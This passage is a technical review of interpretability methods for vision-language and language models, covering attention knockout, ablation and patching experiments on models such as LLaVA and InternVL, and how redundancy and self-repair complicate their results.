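| Model | Route blocked | Layers | Result |
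|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-76B | Image to description | All | F1 of 0.4 |
| InternVL2-76B | Image to request | All | F1 of 0 |
| InternVL2-76B | Either or both of these | All except 20–40 | F1 of 0.75 to 0.81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Image to last position | Any nine | Little change on most tasks |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Question to last position | Nine in the middle | Probability down by up to about 30% on one task |
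| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Image to question | Nine around layers 0–4 | Probability down by about 60% on average |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Image to question | Nine around layer 10 | Probability down by about 21% on four of six tasks |

In both models, the text after the image collects visual information that later positions use. The request to InternVL2 was "describe the image", and its tokens made up less than 5% of the sequence but received over 60% of the attention from the description. When the description could not draw on the image directly, it still named the main objects but left out details. For one photograph, it mentioned a pigeon but not the bagel the pigeon was standing on.

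The F1 of 0 is harder to interpret. The description could still draw on the image directly, but the model apologised repeatedly instead of describing anything. Kaduri and colleagues take this to confirm that the request tokens hold a compressed version of the image. But without access to the image, these tokens may have come to represent a request with no image attached, and the model may have responded to that. In that case, the block both removed a description of the photograph and supplied misleading information.

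Zhang, Yadav and colleagues also separated the patches containing the objects in the question from the rest. Blocking the other patches caused most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches caused most of the later one. They conclude that the model first passes general information about the whole image to the question, and then specific information about the relevant objects.

This is good evidence that background tokens have a causal effect on the answer, but weaker evidence that the background's own content does. LLaVA's image tokens come from a CLIP encoder, whose background patches may already contain information about the objects. The two groups can also differ greatly in size. If the object covers a tenth of the image, the background has nine times as many tokens to block. Blocking random groups of patches of the same sizes would help separate the effect of how many tokens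 are blocked from the effect of where they are.

The two studies seem to disagree about early layers. Kaduri and colleagues found that InternVL2 did not need the image outside layers 20 to 40, while the other study found that blocking the earliest layers had the largest effect in LLaVA. The studies used different models, tasks and measures. An answer's probability can fall by 60%, from 0.9 to 0.36, and still be the highest, whereas the F1 score changes only when the description names different objects.

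### When blocking changes nothing

If blocking a route leaves the output unchanged, the model may not have used that route. In LLaVA, the last position may have taken nothing important directly from the image. But it could also have drawn on the image in other layers, since each test left 31 of the 40 open, or received the same information through the question. In InternVL2, the description still named many objects after losing all direct access to the image, which shows how much the route through the question can mask the effect of blocking the direct one.

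Other heads can carry the same information too. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two components do the same job, removing one may have little effect even though removing both has a large effect. Some heads start attending only after another has stopped. Kamath and colleagues suspect that this happened in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, where they had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to change the answer. When they froze the attention of all the other heads so that none could compensate, they needed to alter fewer than half as many.

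## Experiments that replace tokens, values and head outputs

Attention knockout blocks attention between positions. It doesn't show which of the vectors passed between them mattered, and it can miss a head's effect if another head has the same effect. Researchers can instead replace some of the vectors without blocking attention and measure how the output changes.

### What to put in place of the original

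The meaning of such an experiment depends on the replacement.

| Method | Replacement | What a changed output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The model needs this quantity, or at least a part of it that may be the same for every input |
| Mean ablation | The average over many inputs | The model needs the part that varies between inputs |
| Activation patching | The value from one other input | Some of the difference between the two inputs passes through this quantity |
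| Path patching | The value from another input, but only as one later component receives it | Some of that difference passes along this particular route |

When researchers pick the other input at random, they usually call the method resample ablation.

For activation patching, the two inputs normally differ only in the thing under study. Suppose one photograph shows a dog in a field and another shows the same field without the dog. The "dog" logit is 8 for the first and 3 for the second. Copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises the logit from 3 to 4, so the head restores a fifth of the difference:

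$$\frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{without}}}{L_{\text{with}} - L_{\text{without}}} = \frac{4-3}{8-3} = 0.2$$

Copying in the opposite direction, from the run without the dog into the run with it, damages a component to test whether it is necessary, while restoring a component tests whether it is enough. The two tests can give different results. Suppose either of two heads is enough to raise the logit from 3 to 8. Restoring one recovers the whole difference, but damaging one changes nothing because the other still works. If both heads are necessary, restoring one recovers nothing, and damaging one loses the whole difference.

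Activation patching lets every later component respond, so it measures a total effect. Path patching measures the effect along one route, for example from an early head to a later one:

1. Run the model on both inputs and store the output of every component.
2. Run it on the first input again. Give the early head its output from the second input, and hold all the other components at their stored values.
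3. Record the input that the later head would receive.
4. Run the model on the first input once more, give the later head this altered input, and let everything after it respond.

If the route leads straight to the output layer, the result is the early head's direct effect.

A head's direct effect can be small while its total effect is large. In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) studied BEiT, a vision transformer that fills in masked patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual tokens. They gave it pictures of darts, which are triangles with a notch in one side, and masked the notch. The model usually filled the notch in. One head in the first layer had only a weak direct effect on that choice, but scaling its output to 0.3 of its normal size shifted the predictions towards leaving the notch open. Most of its influence therefore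 probably passes through later layers. Arnold and Gröbner had tried several heads and scaling factors, so this result does not show how common such heads are.

### Separating weights from values, and object from background

Replacing a head's whole output doesn't show whether its weights or its values mattered, or at which positions. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Joseph patched the weighted average of values that head 4 in layer 11 computes for the CLS token, which changed the prediction from tabby cat to Border collie. Because the head attends to the cat's ears and face, Joseph describes this average as collecting information from them. But the patch changed the contributions of all positions together, so the decisive difference could have come from elsewhere in the image. This is also a single demonstration, and Joseph lists the head's behaviour on other images as an open question.

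A four-way test could separate these possibilities. It is a design, not a published result. The researcher runs the model on two photographs with the object in the same place. Write $a_j$ and $p_j$ for the head's weights and projected values on the first photograph, and $a'_j$ and $p'_j$ for those on the second. For a set of positions $S$, swapping in only the weights or only the values from the second run changes the head's output by

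$$\text{weights: } \sum_{j \in S} (a'_j - a_j)\,p_j \qquad\qquad \text{values: } \sum_{j \in S} a_j\,(p'_j - p_j)$$

The researcher does this once for the object patches and once for the background patches, for four swaps in total. After each swap, the rest of the model runs as usual, and they record the change in the answer's logit.

In the earlier dog photograph, the object has a total weight of 0.60 and an average score of 0.2, and the background has a total weight of 0.40 and an average score of 2.0. In the second photograph, a cat replaces the dog. Suppose that each region now has a total weight of 0.50, spread evenly across its tokens, and that the average score along the "dog" direction is 0.1 for the object and 0.4 for the background.

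| Swapped into the dog run | Head's contribution to "dog" | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.92 | 0 |
| Object weights | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Background weights | 1.12 | +0.20 |
| Object values | 0.86 | −0.06 |
| Background values | 0.28 | −0.64 |
| All of these | 0.25 | −0.67 |

The four separate changes add up to −0.52. The remaining −0.15 appears only when weights and values change together.

Only the animal differs between the photographs, so any difference at background positions must come from the animal. In this example, the test would show that the head gets most of its information about the animal from vectors at background positions, where earlier layers put it. Photographs of the same dog in a field and on a beach would test the influence of the scene in the same way.

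Other results would mean other things:

| Swap that changes the answer | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Object values | The head passes on information stored at object positions |
| Background values | The head passes on information stored at background positions, whatever its original source |
| Object weights | The amount the head draws from the object matters, even when the object's values stay the same |
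| Background weights | The amount it draws from the background matters, for example because attention to a sink there keeps its output small |
| None of the four, but the whole output does | Weights and values have to change together, or several small effects add up |
| Not even the whole output | The head doesn't carry the difference, or other components make up for the change |

After the weights in one region are swapped, the head's weights no longer sum to 1. In the example, they sum to 0.90 after the object swap and 1.10 after the background swap. Swapping the scores before the softmax would keep the sum at 1 but would also change the weights in the other region. As an extra comparison, swapping the head's whole attention pattern would show how much the change in the sum matters.

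Researchers have used parts of this test separately. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) changes only the attention weights, making some heads attend equally to the current position and every earlier one. Kim and colleagues replace a head's keys and values at image positions with averages over 100 photographs. That changes both the weights and the values, so we can't tell which change caused the result.

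### Replacing image tokens in LLaVA

A coarser experiment replaces whole image tokens before the language model processes them. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) used it on LLaVA-1.5 to test whether information about an object stays in the tokens at the object's location, or whether the language model relies on high-norm background tokens that act as registers for the whole image.

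The researchers chose COCO photographs that had few other labelled objects and whose target object covered about 2% to 4% of the picture. A model can guess an object from its surroundings, so they kept only the 4,318 photographs in which the model identified the object but failed to do so when noise covered it. They then replaced selected image tokens with the average image token from 50,000 ImageNet photographs.

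The table shows how many of LLaVA-1.5's initially correct answers became wrong in three tests: describing the image, saying whether the object was present, and answering questions such as "What is on the bed?" The last test used a separate set of 100 images. The researchers chose the "highest-gradient" tokens using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each token contributes to the answer.

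| Tokens replaced | Average number | Description | Yes or no | Open question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3% | 15.4% | 33.3% |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8% | 51.3% | 86.7% |
| Object and two rings of neighbours | 60 | 76.9% | 64.1% | 92.2% |
| Register tokens | 3.1 | 5.1% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Highest-gradient tokens | 40 | 48.7% | 35.9% | 50.0% |
| Random tokens | 40 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
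| Random tokens | 250 | 24.4% | 0% | 16.7% |

The information clusters around the object. But replacing only the object's tokens left two thirds of the descriptions intact, and also replacing the adjacent tokens more than doubled the number that failed. Those adjacent tokens are background by position but seem to hold enough information to identify the object. CLIP's attention layers may have put it there. LLaVA-Phi, a related model, showed the same pattern, with 83% to 96% of answers failing when Neo and colleagues replaced the object's tokens and their neighbours.

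The register result shows that LLaVA-1.5 can name a small object without these tokens, but not that the tokens contain no information. Information about the whole image might matter more for naming the main subject of a photograph than for naming an object that covers 3% of it.

The LLaVA-1.5 percentages may also be less precise than they look. In the description and yes-or-no tests, every figure for object, register and high-gradient tokens is a multiple of 1/39, which suggests they come from about 39 photographs, far fewer than 4,318.

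Neo and colleagues also decoded the image tokens with the logit lens. In 170 photographs with larger objects, an average of 23.7% of the object's positions decoded to its name in the best layer for each photograph. This figure is somewhat inflated because the best layer was chosen separately for each photograph. The best layer was usually late in the network, around layer 26 of 33. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%. Some positions decoded to finer details, such as the diamond pattern on a sweater.

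In a photograph of apples, a few background positions decoded to numbers, possibly a count of the apples. Replacing those tokens at the input didn't change the description, but the numbers still appeared at the same positions in later layers. Neo and colleagues suggest that the language model produces them itself. Because the replacement didn't remove the numbers, the experiment can't show whether the model uses them. Replacing the vectors in the later layers where the numbers appear would test that.

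Finally, they blocked attention to the image from the last position, which produces the answer. These are the results for the open questions, where 1.00 means no loss of performance:

| Image tokens blocked from the last position | Layers 1–10 | Layers 15–24 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| All others | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

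They conclude that the model takes information about the object directly from its tokens in the middle and late layers. Blocking this direct route in every layer reduced performance by about a third, while replacing the object's tokens made 87% of the correct answers wrong. Much of the information must therefore reach the last position through other tokens, such as those of the question. It doesn't seem to pass through the last row of image tokens, which Basu and colleagues had earlier suggested as a summary of the image. Blocking the flow of information into that row had no effect.

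### Naming an object and finding it

In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) extended the token replacement to a second task. The models had to list the objects in a photograph and, separately, give the coordinates of a box around a named object. The researchers tested two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a newer model, InternVL3.5-8B, on 2,248 objects. To rule out guessing from context, they used another network to paint over each object with plausible background, and kept only objects the models recognised in the original photograph but not in the edited one.

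The table gives accuracy after replacing tokens with an average. The rows for high-gradient and random tokens show the results of replacing roughly as many tokens as the object covers.

| Tokens replaced | LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming | LLaVA-1.5-7B, box | InternVL3.5-8B, naming | InternVL3.5-8B, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 35.3% | 83.3% | 72.6% |
| Object | 19.4% | 5.9% | 33.2% | 11.3% |
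| Highest-gradient | 44.0% | 15.8% | 71.0% | 16.2% |
| Random | 56.6% | 35.1% | 83.0% | 70.5% |
| Register | 59.5% | 35.1% | 83.4% | 72.6% |

Register tokens again made no difference, even though they were about 4% of InternVL's image tokens. This strengthens the earlier result, but both studies tested particular labelled objects rather than general questions about a scene.

Schaumlöffel and colleagues also copied random tokens from inside the object into the surrounding positions. The predicted box grew to include those positions, which is direct evidence that the models respond to the content of the token vectors. Shuffling the tokens within the object hardly changed box accuracy in the LLaVA models, so the researchers describe the object's tokens as a container whose internal arrangement is largely irrelevant. This description fits InternVL less well, because the same shuffling cut its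 accuracy from 72.6% to 37.7%.

To find the heads involved, they used activation patching on 50 pairs of photographs, one with the object and one without. They copied one head's output at the prompt's positions from the run with the object into the run without it, and measured how much of the difference in perplexity on the correct answer this removed. Few heads had large effects, and these were mostly in layers 11 to 16 in LLaVA and 16 to 22 in InternVL. Zeroing the highest-ranked heads damaged box prediction much more than zeroing the same number of low-ranked heads.

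Removing the heads that mattered most for naming also damaged box prediction. Schaumlöffel and colleagues take this as evidence that the models identify an object first and then locate it. But shared heads could explain part of the damage. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top 50 heads for naming and the top 50 for box prediction have 20 in common, whereas two random sets of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share two or three on average.

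### Ranking heads by removing many at once

Kim and colleagues found less concentrated effects when they removed heads from intact runs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, ablating one head at a time rarely changed the answer's logit much, and in 80% of cases no head accounted for more than 5% of the difference. The two results are compatible because restoring a redundant head can help a lot even if removing it does little.

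They therefore ablated a random 75% of the heads at once and recorded the logit, and did this 10,000 times for each photograph. They fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi} = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h$$

where $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if not, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted logit on a scale from 0 (all heads ablated) to 1 (none ablated). The coefficient $\theta_h$ measures the importance of head $h$. On combinations held back from the fitting, the linear model explained 82% of the variance in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and between 77% and 92% across ten models.

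Kim and colleagues ablated every head in a model, then restored heads in order of importance until the logit reached 80% of normal. This order required fewer heads than ordering them by attention weight or by the effect of ablating each one alone. Lowering the logit to 20% by removing heads from an intact model took many more heads than restoring it to 80%, which also suggests redundancy.

Each coefficient describes a head's average effect when about three quarters of the other heads are disabled. It can reveal a head that normally duplicates another, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing that head from an otherwise intact model.

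The outputs of some influential heads contained information about the scene. Kim and colleagues decoded the outputs of the top five heads for three photographs. For a boat, most of the five outputs decoded to words such as "boat" and "ship", but one decoded to "water", "fish", "ocean" and "sea". For a dog, one decoded to "Nature" and "Safari". These words don't show where the information came from, since the boat's own patches may already contain information about water.

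### Attention weights as a guide to importance

Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between a head's importance and its attention to the image. In the LLaVA models, many early heads attended strongly to the image but contributed little. But for individual image tokens, attention and importance had a correlation of 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The two comparisons used attention differently. For heads, the researchers averaged attention over about 20 text tokens. Most of those barely mattered, since keeping the image information at only three tokens, all in the marker that opens the model's turn, preserved 97.7% of the logit. For image tokens, they weighted each head and text token by its measured causal importance before adding up the attention. The 0.70 is therefore evidence that attention identifies important tokens fairly well once researchers know which heads and text positions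 matter, but not that a plain average of attention maps would do as well.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, reports a clearer mismatch between attention weight and causal effect outside images. The model is a two-layer transformer that classifies elliptic curves from a sequence of 128 numbers computed from each curve. Konda replaced the residual vector at one position at a time with the vector from another input. Position 31 had the largest effect, 0.034 on a scale where 1 means the output changes fully to that of the other input, but it received an attention weight below 0.01. Position 11 received a weight of 0.101, and its effect was below 0.01.

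The attention figures come from one of the four heads in the first layer, while the patch changes what every head can read from position 31, so another head may have attended to it. Attention weights also matched the broader pattern of influence, since heads concentrated on prime-numbered positions and six of the seven most influential positions were prime.

### Unnatural vectors and arbitrary baselines

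A common objection to all these methods, not only zero ablation, is that the replacement may be unlike anything the model normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) tested three common ways of editing vectors. The edited vectors differed more from natural ones than samples of natural vectors differed from each other, even when the model's behaviour seemed right.

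An edit can also produce the expected answer through an unexpected mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes work by Makelov and colleagues in which replacing part of a vector produced the expected answer by activating a parallel pathway that is normally dormant. Wu and colleagues dispute how common this is in practice.

Using the value from a similar real input reduces the risk that the replacement itself causes damage, and a random control shows how much damage it does cause. Neo and colleagues' average token may be unnatural, particularly since averaging vectors that point in different directions produces a shorter vector. But inserting it at 40 random positions did almost no harm, so its unnaturalness can't be the only reason that replacing object tokens causes damage.

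Researchers can also measure how unusual an edited vector is. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) records the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's normal outputs and computes the distance

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a-\mu)}$$

for an edited output $a$. By default it flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged edit as harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the two inputs. The threshold needs adjusting for the number of dimensions. For a normal distribution in 64 dimensions, even a typical natural vector has a distance of about 8. A large effect also isn't evidence of an artificial one, so a flag is better used as a reason to repeat the experiment with another replacement.

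Zero, an average and another input's value can also give very different results. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacements on one scale. They take two inputs that differ in the property under study and write $m$ for the midpoint between a component's values on them. If its original value is $a$, replacing it with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{v - m}{a - m}$$

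The original value has a dose of 1, the other input's value has a dose of −1, and the midpoint between them has a dose of 0. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on the original input, a true statement, and 2 on the other input, a false one, with an average of 5 over many texts. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0.5, which removes half of the signal that separates true from false. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its size. Either ablation alone would give a misleading impression of the effect of "removing" the neuron.

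The choice of measure matters too. For example, a large change in the logit difference can barely change a probability that is already near 1. With two possible answers, lowering their logit difference by 1 reduces a probability of 0.99 to 0.97, but one of 0.50 to 0.27. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* cites reviews by Zhang and Nanda and by Heimersheim and Nanda that discuss how to choose the measure and the second input.

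### When other components compensate

Even a well-chosen replacement can have little effect because later components compensate for it, which is called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measure self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to that logit and removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

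Researchers replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text, in models of several families and sizes. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, meaning that later components compensated for the lost contribution. This compensation was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

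Part of it requires no response from another head or MLP. Removing a head often shortens the final vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies everything that remains. If that number changes from $S$ to $S'$, and $\Delta DE$ is the change in the head's direct effect, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

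In the earlier example, removing a contribution of 2 lowered the logit by only 1.33, and normalisation alone caused the difference. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. Its effect depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the normalisation divisor fell in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For another head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had contributed positively to it.

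Self-repair also comes from components that normally counteract the removed one. GPT-2 small has "name mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in a sentence, and "negative" heads, which lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that removing the name movers gives the negative heads less to suppress. Two negative heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

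Ahmad and colleagues argue that this is the general explanation. They studied true-or-false judgements in four language models and varied the strength of the one or two neurons that mattered most in each. Of 81 later components that these neurons could affect, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the neurons' strength, and 52 of those opposed the neurons' signal. A proportional change suggests that a component opposed the signal all along and had less to oppose after the ablation, because the contribution of a backup that switches on only when needed would stay flat and then rise.

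This is good evidence about those components, but it does not give a single explanation for self-repair. The researchers chose components whose weights favoured or suppressed words for truth and falsehood, and the straight line held only between the natural values of the two inputs. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%, perhaps because they altered one or two neurons rather than whole heads. *Copy Suppression* found that GPT-2 small's backup heads use a different mechanism from the negative heads.

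Researchers can look for backups by removing the main components first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried this with the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. When it ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from the intact model, a backup head ranked above another head 60% of the time, where chance is 50%. This rose to 94% when it ranked heads by how much their importance grew after removing the three main name movers.

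Duplicate sources of information cause the same problem even without self-repair. InternVL receives each photograph twice, once as a small overview and once as detailed tiles. Schaumlöffel and colleagues found that replacing the object's tokens in the overview alone lowered naming accuracy by 9.5 points, and replacing them in the tiles alone lowered it by 6.6. Replacing them in both lowered it by 50.1. Testing only one view at a time would have made the object's tokens look almost unimportant.

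Removing components in groups, as Gema and colleagues did with their retrieval heads, avoids much of this underestimation but takes the model further from its normal operation. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that patching results include interactions between components, and that these interactions grow as the replacement gets further from the original. Comparing single, paired and group removals, with random groups of the same size as a control, helps to distinguish redundancy from general damage.
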